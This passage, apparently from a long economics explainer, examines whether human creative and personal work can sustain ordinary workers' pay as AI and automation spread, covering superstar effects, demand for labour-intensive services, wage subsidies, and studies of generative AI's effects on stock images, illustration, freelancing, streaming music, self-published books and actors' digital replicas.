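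A smaller share for the stars could in principle make up for weak demand. To keep ordinary pay at $25,250 when spending rises by 20%, the stars' share would have to fall from 50% to about 16%. That might happen if many of the newcomers were close rivals to the stars, but is much less likely if the stars owe their position to fame.

Crowding can also lower ordinary pay in personal work, where people are protected from the superstar effect. In the earlier example of a town that needs 20 piano teachers, each earned $69,000 a year. If 20 former accountants also start teaching, and neither the fee nor the number of pupils changes, each teacher earns $34,500. Some newcomers would probably charge less, which might attract more pupils, but families would have to buy far more lessons for all 40 teachers to earn $69,000.

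### Who would accept $15,100?

The number of newcomers has so far been assumed, but people decide whether to enter partly based on the pay. Someone who knows she won't be a star and values the pleasure of performing at $10,000 a year will accept $15,100 only if she can't earn more than $25,100 elsewhere. Someone who gets no pleasure from performing will accept it only if she can't earn more than $15,100 elsewhere, which is about $7.25 an hour for a full-time year. A laid-off accountant who could retrain as a nurse would have little reason to become a performer instead.

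She might still enter if she overrates her chances. If she believes she has a 1% chance of earning $3 million, she will put her expected income at about $45,000 rather than $15,100. If the same 100 stars keep their places, she has no such chance and will be disappointed. A large prize can therefore attract people even when reasonable jobs exist elsewhere, as in Smith's lottery.

Most realistic people, though, would accept pay this low only if their alternatives were very poor, so the worry is about the whole labour market. If care work, teaching and skilled trades keep paying well, people will leave the arts, or never enter, long before ordinary pay there falls by 40%. If those jobs disappear too, pay in the arts could fall this far, but so would pay in most other work that people can still do.

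Free entry also weakens the benefit of higher spending for ordinary performers. Suppose spending doubles to $1 billion, and plenty of people would still perform for $15,100. If stars take half the money, newcomers keep arriving until the other half provides only $15,100 for each remaining performer, which happens at about 33,000 performers. Higher spending therefore raises ordinary pay at first, but later mostly supports more performers at the old level. Ordinary pay rises permanently only if the extra demand, in the arts or elsewhere, is large enough to improve people's outside options, or if few of the potential newcomers can do the work well.

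A public income large enough for everyone to live on would also let people perform for $5,000 a year because they enjoyed it. Ireland's results suggest that many artists would do more creative work if they could afford to. Pay from art might then become very low without making performers poor, but anyone who hoped to live well from it would be competing with many people willing to work for little.

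### Do too many people enter?

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that contests with very large prizes attract too many contestants. One reason they gave is overconfidence. The other is that each entrant ignores how much she lowers the others' chances of winning, even if she knows the odds exactly. Similarly, an extra fishing boat on a crowded lake catches plenty of fish, but the other boats would have caught most of them.

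If each of the 10,000 performers in the example has an equal chance of becoming a star, each has an expected income of $50,000. A physiotherapist who earns $60,000, and to whom the extra enjoyment of performing is worth $10,000, is indifferent between the two jobs. But if audiences spend the same $500 million whether or not she joins, nearly all of her expected $50,000 is money other performers would otherwise have earned. If she switches, patients lose $60,000 worth of physiotherapy, while she enjoys her work more and audiences have one more performer to choose from.

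That extra choice may be valuable, because audiences get more variety and some newcomers turn out to be better than the existing stars. In Terviö's model, the film industry tries out too few newcomers. Frank and Cook's argument is more convincing for people who compete for a fixed number of prizes with similar acts than for people who offer something new.

Frank and Cook's argument about waste also depends on what entrants give up. If a machine can do a physiotherapist's job just as well for almost nothing, society loses very little when she leaves to perform. Automation would therefore make the large number of performers less wasteful, even as it lowered their pay. Frank and Cook favoured more progressive taxes, partly because smaller prizes would attract fewer entrants. Such a tax might discourage someone from leaving a good job in the hope of stardom, but it would do little to deter someone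 with no other job to go to.

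## Is there enough demand for performers who are not stars?

If many more people become performers, spending on their work must grow about as fast as their numbers to keep the typical performer's pay from falling. Some economists expect demand for human work to grow a great deal as machines make everything else cheaper. Their argument covers nurses, teachers and waiters as well as bar bands, so it is mostly about whether people who will never be famous can earn a living.

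### Jobs that survived the machines

Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group gives the example of the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. It played music from holes in a roll of paper, and a person only had to pump the pedals. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, while player pianos have almost disappeared. Recordings were more serious competition, because anyone can now hear some of the greatest concerts ever played for almost nothing. Yet bars in nearly every American town still pay live bands, and Ozimek points out that some of these bands are terrible. More than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

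A count like that can rise even as musicians become a smaller share of the population. A commenter on Ozimek's essay noted that the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown about four and a half times. On those figures, the country went from one musician for every 950 people to one for every 1,700, even though Americans became much richer. If musicians' average pay only kept pace with average income, their share of national income has fallen by almost half.

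Ozimek's other main example is the waiter. In 2013, 125 Chili's restaurants introduced tablets that let diners order and pay without a waiter, and thousands of restaurants now have them. The United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1% over the next decade. Expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets, which suggests that people with money to spend prefer human service.

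But waiters may have kept their jobs because a tablet can't carry plates or clear a table. If so, we can't infer much from them about a robot that does all of the work. The bar pianist is better evidence, since a recording can replace all of the music and some customers still want the pianist.

### Why orchestras get more expensive

Krueger considered Baumol and Bowen's disease, also called the **cost disease**, as a possible reason for rising ticket prices. The example of an orchestra shows how it affects jobs as well as prices.

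Suppose a factory worker earns $100 a day and makes 10 chairs, so the labour in each chair costs $10. An orchestra has 80 players who earn the same, so it costs $8,000 a day. If it plays one concert a day in a 1,000-seat hall, the labour costs $8 a seat. New machines then let the factory worker make 40 chairs a day, and his pay rises to $400. The orchestra still needs 80 players for the same symphony, and it must pay them $400 too, or they will leave for the factory. The labour cost of a seat rises to $32, while that of a chair stays at $10.

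Concerts have become four times as expensive relative to chairs, but they are no harder to afford, because a seat still costs 8% of a day's pay. If people attend as often as they used to, the orchestra employs the same share of workers and takes the same share of income. These shares grow only if people spend some of their new wealth on more concerts. The cost disease therefore explains why human work becomes expensive, but we can't use it to predict whether more people will do that work.

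Imas regards the cost disease as good news for workers in an automated economy, because spending and jobs would move to the services that machines can't make cheaper. But the orchestra players' pay rose because the factory was competing to hire them. If machines make the chairs without workers, that competition disappears, and the players' pay depends on how much audiences will spend and how many other people want to play.

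### What people buy as they get richer

Imas relies mainly on a different mechanism. Cheaper goods leave people with more money, and he expects them to spend much of it on the relational sector. He compares this to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food took a smaller share of their income, people bought more of other things.

Rich households' spending gives some idea of what those other things might be. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and Imas reports that the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. His experiments also suggest that people like owning what others can't have, a desire that is hard to satisfy completely.

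The **income elasticity** of a good measures how strongly spending on it rises as people get richer. If spending on concerts rises by 15% when incomes rise by 10%, the elasticity is about 1.5, and concerts take a growing share of the budget. If the elasticity is below one, that share shrinks as incomes rise.

For historical evidence, Imas cites *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015). They studied how employment moved between agriculture, manufacturing and services in 39 countries after the Second World War. People might have bought relatively more services because relative prices changed or because they became richer. In a 2019 revision, they found that rising incomes accounted for over 75% of the shift. A 2020 draft by Comin and colleagues gives the figure as over 73%.

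This is good evidence that richer people buy different things, but weaker evidence that they will pay for human company:

- The percentage is a share of the changes that the model predicts. In the 2020 draft, the model accounts for only 29% of the variation in employment shares within countries.
- Timo Boppart, using American data and a different model, found that prices and incomes mattered about equally.
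- "Services" includes banks and phone companies as well as schools. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy into nine sectors, the highest elasticity was in finance, insurance and real estate.
- The effect is smaller in rich countries. The elasticity for services in 2000 was 1.29 in Tanzania but only 1.04 in the Netherlands. At 1.04, a country that spends 70% of its budget on services would spend about 72% after its total spending doubled.

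The last of these is partly arithmetic, because spending that already makes up most of a budget can't grow much faster than the budget. Spending on a small part of services, such as live music, could still grow quickly.

### A model in which human work takes over

Trammell is more sceptical than Imas, but he begins by showing how human work *could* come to dominate the economy. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

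u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods each person has and L is the quantity of human work, such as concerts. Nobody in this example cares much about human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, while human work can never add more than one. But machines can keep increasing K, whereas L can't grow much because there is at most one worker per person.

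In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that a little more of it would bring, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives spending. If L stays at 1, the results are:

| Machine-made goods per person | Price of human work, in machine-made goods | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|---|
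| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

By the last row, people have so many machine-made goods that one more would make almost no difference. The price of 810 applies only to a tiny extra amount of human work, but for a whole extra unit, a person would give up about six of her ten machine-made goods. As K grows, the labour share approaches 100%.

Human work is also a luxury in this example. When there are 5 units of machine-made goods per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human work, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of her budget on it. Trammell thinks most economic models underrate this possibility because they combine all goods into a single "output" and assume rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way.

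### Why Trammell expects the opposite

In the table, people get tired of machine-made goods as they have more and more of the same ones, but in reality companies keep inventing new goods. Trammell represents this with a ceiling on satisfaction that rises over time. Suppose machine-made goods increase from 1 to 10 units per person, as in the table, but inventions raise the ceiling from 10 to 100 and people get tired of the goods only a tenth as fast. The share of spending on human work then falls from 9% to 1%, instead of rising to 99%.

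He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. People there produced horses, cheese and yurts, and could expect to get better at it, while a song would always take a singer the same amount of time. The economist could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses they wanted and spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, we still spend almost none of our income on songs, because new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace, kept giving people more to want.

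Individual products have often lost market share in this way. Original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although many people still like it and only one company can make it. Growing demand for soda gave other companies a reason to invent alternatives. Trammell expects the same to happen to human performers. If concerts became extremely expensive, inventors would have an enormous incentive to create entertainment that people liked almost as much.

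Human work also takes up the customer's time. In another version of Trammell's model, a person spends a fraction L of her time with human performers and the rest on machine-made entertainment:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

An hour of machine-made entertainment of quality N is worth N(1 − e^(−K)), while an hour with a human performer is worth 1. Once the machine-made hour is worth more than 1, she won't go to a concert even if it is free, because she would rather spend the hour on machine-made entertainment.

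This all-or-nothing result holds only if people never get bored, so that the hundredth hour of machine-made entertainment is as good as the first. People who wanted variety would probably divide their time between machines and humans, but they might become choosier about which humans they watched. Trammell notes that an audience can enjoy years of human effort in a few minutes by watching a virtuoso play a song that took years to write. He suggests that pay may fall for nearly everyone except a few exceptional musicians, much as people still breed racehorses but have little use for ordinary horses. If he is right, the limits on audiences' time would strengthen the superstar effect.

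Finally, some things besides human work will stay scarce because machines can't multiply them, such as natural beaches and clear flight paths for private jets. Some spending is competitive, as when each side in a lawsuit needs better legal help because the other side has it. People may also never tire of buying extra years of life or giving to charity. They could spend the money that Imas expects to go to human work on any of these instead. Trammell concludes that people's preference for human work will probably slow the long-run fall in the labour share but not stop it.

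### A race between preferences and technology

American data show both sides of this argument at work. Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, counting the labour at every stage of production. Economic growth should therefore raise the labour share. But equipment also became cheaper, which encouraged companies to replace workers. Hubmer used a model to estimate how much each force changed the labour share, in percentage points:

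| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| People got richer and bought more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Companies replaced workers with equipment | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Buyers switched to goods that equipment had made cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +0.4 | −5.5 |

The two main forces roughly cancelled out until the early 1980s. Then the price of equipment began to fall faster, and technology won.

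Trammell reads this as support for his view. Hubmer's data divide the economy into 362 goods, but each is a changing collection of products, and Trammell thinks the newer ones tend to use more capital. Companies kept finding new things for machines to do, and this outweighed people's growing taste for labour-intensive goods. Imas emphasises that this taste existed throughout. Spending can move towards sectors that use a lot of human work even while the labour share of the whole economy falls.

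Both readings fit the numbers. But buyers of a labour-intensive product don't necessarily care about the people who make it. Some services use a lot of labour only because no machine could do the job. If AI can do it, richer people may keep buying the service without supporting any human jobs, so the first row of the table could shrink.

In reply to Trammell, Imas says he predicts only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that the labour share will rise or hold steady. He also interprets the history differently. Machine-made shirts replaced handmade ones when most families could barely afford clothes, so price mattered more than who made them. Once basic goods cost very little, people may again pay for human-made ones. As evidence, he points to billionaires, who can buy anything a machine can make but still pay for handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

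In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answered that how the rich spend in one period is a poor guide to how everyone will spend in a later one. You couldn't predict how an American on $40,000 spends money today by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income. I wouldn't expect to learn much about Spotify from the singers a medieval lord hired, either. Today's billionaires are somewhat better evidence, because they choose human work when machine-made alternatives are plentiful, but those alternatives don't yet include what AI might produce.

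The deepest disagreement is about which jobs to count. In an interview for Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, Imas called performers and art "red herrings" and said he was thinking of people like nurses, teachers and baristas, so singers' tiny share of income is weak evidence against him. The past growth of teaching and nursing gives him little support, though, because people needed human teachers and nurses whether or not they valued human contact.

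### Labour share, jobs and the spread of pay

A falling labour share doesn't by itself mean that jobs disappear or that ordinary workers get poorer. Nor does plentiful human work mean that it pays people equally. Take an economy of 100 workers, one of whom may become a star, with prices held constant:

| | Total income | Labour share | Star's share of all pay | Each of the other 99 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
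| Today | $10 million | 60% | 1% | $60,000 |
| Machines raise income, equal pay | $100 million | 20% | 1% | $200,000 |
| The same, with a star | $100 million | 20% | 50% | $101,000 |
| Labour share falls further, with a star | $100 million | 5% | 50% | $25,300 |

All 100 people have jobs in every row, and in the last three they could all be doing human-valued work. Even if Trammell is right about the labour share and Imas is right about jobs, ordinary workers might still end up with anywhere from $25,300 to $200,000. Neither economist's model determines how pay is divided, because both treat all human work as alike.

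*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* reports that the sectors richer people favour employ many high-skilled and many low-skilled workers, but relatively few in between. As incomes in the United States rose between 1980 and 2016, spending shifted towards these sectors. This shift accounted for 42% of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages and 210% of the rise in low-skilled workers' relative wages, so on its own it would have raised low-skilled workers' relative wages about twice as much as they actually rose. The demand Imas expects could therefore help waiters and cleaners as well as surgeons. It might do less for people in the middle, who include many of the office workers whose jobs are at risk.

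Demand might also divide into many small markets. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns expects the relational sector to consist of many fields, each with its own idea of excellence, but notes that each may still have its own superstars. The best reviewer of fountain pens may have far more followers than the tenth-best, even though few people outside the field know either.

More niches would create more stars but might not raise other performers' earnings much. In the earlier example, 10,000 performers shared $500 million, and 100 stars took half, leaving everyone else with about $25,250 each. Suppose those performers instead work in 1,000 niches of ten people, and the top earner in each niche takes half of its $500,000. The 1,000 top earners then make $250,000 each, and the share going to the top 1% of all performers falls from 50% to 5%. But the other 9,000 performers still earn only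 about $27,800 each.

### How much can an hour of personal work earn?

The nurses and teachers in Imas's account mostly do personal work, or something close to it, so they don't compete with one another for an audience of millions. Each can serve only a limited number of people, which protects them from competition with stars but also limits what they can earn. The piano teacher who gives 1,150 lessons a year at $60 each would have to charge about $870 a lesson to make $1 million. A recording artist can make that much without charging any listener more than a few dollars.

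Her customers' incomes also limit how much she can earn. A parent who takes home $30 an hour has to work two hours to pay for a $60 lesson. If everyone lived by selling personal work to everyone else, people could, on average, buy only as many hours as they sold. A few teachers could earn much more than their customers, but teachers in general could do so only if each customer bought a small amount of their time.

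The teacher can get around this by finding richer customers or teaching several pupils at once. A class of 20 who pay $10 each brings in $200 an hour, and each family pays much less than before. But the town then needs fewer teachers, and the most popular one can fill a larger class. Teaching becomes more like giving a concert, and the superstar effect begins to return.

### Who would pay?

If most income goes to the owners of machines, workers can't make up for the lost income by hiring one another. In *Who Pays for What Remains?*, Vishnoi observes that a teacher can pay a musician and the musician can pay a carer, but they all need food and housing too, and the money they spend on those stops circulating among them.

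The leak is easy to calculate. Suppose people who do human work have no other income, spend 30% of their earnings on one another and spend the rest on goods from companies that employ nobody. If the owners of those companies spend $70 billion a year on human work, the workers earn $100 billion in total, $70 billion from the owners and $30 billion from each other. In general,

workers' earnings = owners' spending ÷ (1 − share that workers spend on each other)

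If the workers spent 60% of their earnings on one another, the same $70 billion from the owners would support $175 billion in earnings. But without any spending by the owners, the workers would earn nothing, however much they valued one another's work.

Imas takes this danger seriously. In earlier work he showed that an economy could even shrink if workers lost their incomes while owners already had everything they wanted. He now thinks this is less likely, because owners who want status or exclusive goods will always find something else to buy from people. Trammell doubts that the desire for status will have this effect, because rich people can also compete by owning a sports team or a rocket company, or by ranking higher among the world's wealthiest people. Money they invest this way need not pay for human work if machines build the assets.

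Even if owners spend freely, they may not spend on ordinary performers. An owner with $1 million a year for music could pay for about 16,700 piano lessons at $60 each, but a year has only 8,760 hours. He is more likely to pay a famous pianist to play at his house. If 1,000 households had $1,000 each instead, each could buy a lesson about every three weeks, and the town's teachers would get the money. Demand from a few very rich people tends to create stars even in personal work, as it does among painters, while the same spending by many households supports more people who are merely good.

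An owner could fund a local orchestra or pay for other people's lessons. Vishnoi objects to relying on this because patrons choose what they like, and may support the symphony orchestra but ignore the reggae band. He would combine broader ownership of the machines with public spending on places such as schools, libraries and community theatres, where money passes through more people before it leaks away.

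### A subsidy for low-paid work

Ozimek thinks the income problem is political rather than economic. If AI makes the country much richer, the government can afford to redistribute some of the gains, and people who receive the money will spend part of it on restaurants, personal trainers and handmade goods. But he also believes work itself is good for people and worries that redistribution might make them want to work less. So he and his colleague Ben Glasner propose a **wage subsidy**, in which the government adds to what low-paid workers earn.

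Suppose a café would pay a pianist $10 an hour, but she won't play for less than $14. Without a subsidy, the café won't hire her. If the government adds $6, she receives $16, the café gets its music for $10, and both are better off. Unlike Ireland's basic income for artists, this subsidy depends on someone wanting to hire her, so it encourages work that has at least some buyers but doesn't help a performer whom nobody would pay.

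A subsidy can turn weak demand into a job with reasonable pay, but there has to be some demand to begin with, which is why the survival of bar bands and waiters matters so much to Ozimek. A subsidy suits the market he describes, where customers like having a human performer but not enough to pay her a living wage.

The pianist may not keep the whole subsidy. If ten others would also play for $14 an hour, including the subsidy, the café can cut its own payment from $10 to $8, and she receives $14 instead of $16. The more people who want to perform, the more of the subsidy goes to cafés and their customers. The scheme would still create work, but it would raise pay much less in a crowded field.

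Musicians would also be harder to cover than waiters. Self-employed people hold almost half of musician and singer jobs in the United States, and they have no payroll record of their hours. A guitarist who earns $200 for a wedding might have played for four hours and practised for twenty. If the subsidy counts only the four hours of playing, he earns $50 an hour and gets nothing. If it counts all twenty-four, he earns about $8 an hour and qualifies, but the government has to rely on his own report of the practice.

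## Does generative AI make human talent scarcer or easier to replace?

A bar that hires a pianist wants a person in the room, but many buyers of creative work don't care who made it. A company that needs ten seconds of music for a training video will usually take anything that fits. Generative AI, which produces text, images, music and video on request, competes most directly for this competent but anonymous work.

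AI could also change creative pay in three other ways. It may narrow the gaps in quality by helping weak creators more than strong ones. Stars can license their voices and faces for use in many places at once. Some buyers may pay more for human work once machine-made work is widespread.

### Work that nobody signs

Stock images are about as anonymous as art gets. In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace began to let people sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them. It kept AI out of some markets, such as those for images containing brand names, for legal reasons. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the two kinds of market using difference-in-differences:

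| | Monthly change where the site allowed AI images |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% |
| Sellers who don't use AI | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |

Buyers got more choice and bought more images. But sales grew much less than the number of sellers, so the average seller sold about a quarter fewer images. Sellers couldn't charge more to make up the difference, because the site sets the price and gives them a third of it. The sellers who left seem to have been mostly the weaker ones, since the quality of new non-AI images rose afterwards. Human photographers did better in markets for pictures of people. Goldberg and Lam suggest this is partly because sellers need a signed release from anyone whose likeness they use, which is harder to get for an AI image.

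AI also affected artists who never used it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, after a popular image generator came out in October 2022. By November, AI had produced 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. Compared with comic artists, illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10%, and those who linked to commercial pages cut theirs by 14%. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Bookmarks matter for income because many of these artists give pictures away to attract paying subscribers.

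Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found a larger drop, 21%, among digital artists on another site, DeviantArt. Kim and colleagues think studies of popular or productive artists overstate the average effect, because the drop on Pixiv was much larger among the 1% who posted most. Neither result measures earnings, and the most prolific artists aren't necessarily the best paid.

Freelance marketplaces show more directly which jobs clients have stopped offering. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole site. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI leaves plenty of work for freelancers, but their data show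 that the kinds of work people often do with ChatGPT mostly shrank as a share of Upwork posts.

Earlier studies also found losses in pay. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing jobs exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a 17% drop in job posts for image creation. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes research in which top-rated freelancers did no better than others and may have done worse. This may be because a client who needed a product description chose a five-star writer for her reliability, rather than because he wanted her in particular.

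Many freelancers use the same tools that threaten their work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing human work. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. This helps him only until his clients realise they can use AI to make logos themselves.

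### Half of the uploads but little of the listening

AI has had a much smaller effect on music streaming. The French service Deezer receives about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, and on the busiest days of June 2026 they made up more than half of new uploads. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that these tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 may have been faked to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

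AI tracks share a royalty pool with human musicians and take money from it only when people play them. Critics worry that this will reduce what human musicians earn, and an entertainment lawyer quoted in Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) expects AI tracks to drown out human music "by simple math". If AI music had 0.45% of paid streams, a musician who would otherwise generate $10,000 would lose $45. The AI editing company Kapwing estimates in Paste Magazine's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* that the ten most successful AI acts have made about $2.4 million from Spotify altogether. That is a tiny fraction of what Spotify pays out in a year.

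Deezer's figures probably understate how well AI music could do elsewhere, because Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The figures also leave out music that people make for their own use. The song generator Suno had more than two million paying subscribers by February 2026. Some are hobbyists who would never have hired a musician, but others would once have paid for a jingle or a backing track.

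AI has gone further in self-published fiction. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 novels sold on Amazon through an AI detector. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles and 12% of early sales. Their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

The number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold over roughly the same period, but revenue grew only ninefold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. That drop overstates the problem because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, while later quarters include many older books whose sales had faded.

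Comparing books over their first 90 days on sale is fairer. Over that period, 2025 releases earned less revenue per selling book than 2023 releases in seven of eight genres, even among books with no AI text. The exception was the fantasy and horror group, where AI arrived latest and spread least, and revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. Readers' tastes may also have changed between genres, but we would expect this pattern if AI books were taking sales from human authors.

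Humans still write most of the best-selling books. Books with no detected AI text made up 63% of the sample and 73% of the top 5% by early sales. But books with AI text can also be hits. One pen name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon's commission, from eight books with substantial AI text.

Rules on AI content probably explain part of the difference between books and music. Deezer labels AI tracks and doesn't recommend them, whereas none of the novels had a disclosure of whether AI helped write them. Human authors also lost more ground in genres where many books are in Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that pays authors from a shared pool, much as Spotify pays musicians.

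### If everyone gets better, does pay become more equal?

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar result for fiction in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and some could ask an AI for up to five ideas. With this help, readers rated the least creative writers' stories about 11% more novel and up to 27% better written, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. The AI-assisted stories also resembled one another more than the unassisted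 ones did.

AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled people but doesn't close it. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists got better results from image generators than laypeople did.

How much a narrower spread of talent would equalize pay depends on whether the inequality comes mainly from differences in talent or in stage size. In the earlier example of Koenig's model, where stage sizes varied far more than talent (α was 0.58, β was 0.02 and φ was 0.9), the top 1% of performers received about 22% of pay. If AI halves the spread of talent, β, to 0.01, they still receive about 20%, because someone still gets the biggest audience and it is as large as before.

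Performers as a group lose much more. Their share of revenue, β/(α+β), falls from 3.3% to 1.7%, because stage owners can replace them more easily. Fame still protects a singer whose fans care about her in particular, and AI doesn't spread fame more evenly.

Narrowing the spread of talent makes pay more equal mostly in personal work, where everyone's audience is about the same size and pay is already fairly equal. In the piano teacher example, a teacher at the top-1% mark earned 48% more than the median teacher. If AI halved the spread of talent among teachers, she would earn only 22% more.

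Some evidence suggests that attention can also spread out. Among artists who adopted image generators, other users' favourites became less concentrated on a few people. But this comparison covers only adopters, and fewer than 0.5% of Pixiv's established artists adopted AI, so it doesn't show that attention became more equal among artists as a whole.

Pay can fall even as it becomes more equal. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, point out that a worker can become more productive and still lose bargaining power if many other people can now do the same work. For example, an illustrator who finishes twice as many pictures a week earns 20% less if the price per picture falls by 60%.

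### A star in several places at once

A film actor can be on only one set at a time and usually performs in one language. Licensing a digital copy of her voice or face removes some of these limits, so it is a new form of scale-related technical change. In November 2025 the actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals with the AI voice company ElevenLabs. McConaughey uses the copy of his voice for a Spanish audio edition of his newsletter.

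The contract that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won in 2023 protects actors from some uses of these copies. A studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica of her. If it uses the replica in her place in the same production, it must pay her for the days she would have worked, so it can't save on her wages by scanning her. But a willing star can still use replicas to appear in more films than she could make in person.

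If studios cast 100 leading roles a year and each star can play two, there is work for 50 stars. If digital replicas let each star play five, 20 stars are enough. The other 30 lose their leading roles even if every actor consents and every studio pays.

A studio might also use a synthetic performer. In September 2025 the company Particle6 presented a synthetic actress named Tilly Norwood at the Zurich Film Festival and said that talent agencies were interested in representing her. SAG-AFTRA replied that she was "not an actor" (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026, *Dream Machine*). Synthetic performers probably threaten actors in small roles, such as a waiter, more than established stars, because people buy tickets to see the stars.

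The largest AI deals in music so far cover recordings. The major record labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their music without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner settled with both companies the following month, while Sony's lawsuits were ongoing in August 2026. The settlements generally move towards licences for training, and Universal lets its artists choose whether to take part. Spotify has been preparing a tool for subscribers to make AI covers and remixes of their favourite songs, according to On Point's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*. Fans will presumably remix songs they already know, which favours artists who are already famous.

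Licence fees could therefore be as unequal as streaming royalties. Suppose an AI company paid $100 million and labels divided it in proportion to Spotify royalties. Before the labels took their cut, about 1,540 artists would share half of the money, or around $32,000 each, while Spotify's almost 250,000 other professional and aspiring artists would get about $200 each.

In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings for AI use without paying or crediting the union members who played on them. The labels argue that the existing union agreement doesn't cover AI compensation. If they win, the singer on a hit record could earn AI licence fees from it while the session musicians get none.

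### Will people pay more for human work?

Imas expects many workers to become harder to replace, partly because of two sets of experiments. In the first, he and Kristof Madarász asked people how much they would pay for a product. Some learned that a randomly chosen group of others would have no chance to get it, and they were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product. Buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to show off, and the exclusion was random, so it wasn't a sign of quality. They seem to have wanted the product more just because others couldn't have it.

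This experiment didn't compare human work with machine work. A company could make a single object by machine and then destroy the design, so the buyer would own something nobody else could have.

Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical art prints in an auction designed so that it was in their interest to bid what a print was worth to them. The researchers varied how much AI had reportedly contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas attributes the difference to AI art feeling reproducible even when only one copy exists.

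The 44% is the value exclusivity adds to a human-made print, not the premium people pay for human work over AI work. If a human-made print and an AI-made one were each worth $20 when there were many copies, a single copy would be worth $28.80 if human-made and $24.20 if AI-made, so exclusivity would give the human artist a 19% advantage. Mandel and Imas also found a separate penalty for AI art, and even a little AI involvement lowered bids by a surprisingly large amount.

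Other experiments find a similar bias against AI. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 experiments in which people rated creative writing lower when it was labelled as AI-written. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, labelling a picture as AI-made lowered estimates of its monetary value and the skill involved more than it lowered judgements of its complexity or emotion. The bias was weaker when people didn't compare human and AI pictures directly, so a shopper who sees only one poster may care less about its origin than these experiments suggest.

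Exclusivity also suits some kinds of creative work much better than others. A painter can sell a unique canvas, and a singer can perform for 50 people. A novelist who sells a million copies can't offer most of her readers anything exclusive, although they may still value that a person wrote the book.

### What if buyers can't tell?

In these experiments, the researchers told participants whether a person or AI had made each work. Without that information, most people can't tell. Columbia Business School describes a test with 28 pictures, half lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. Participants generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could.

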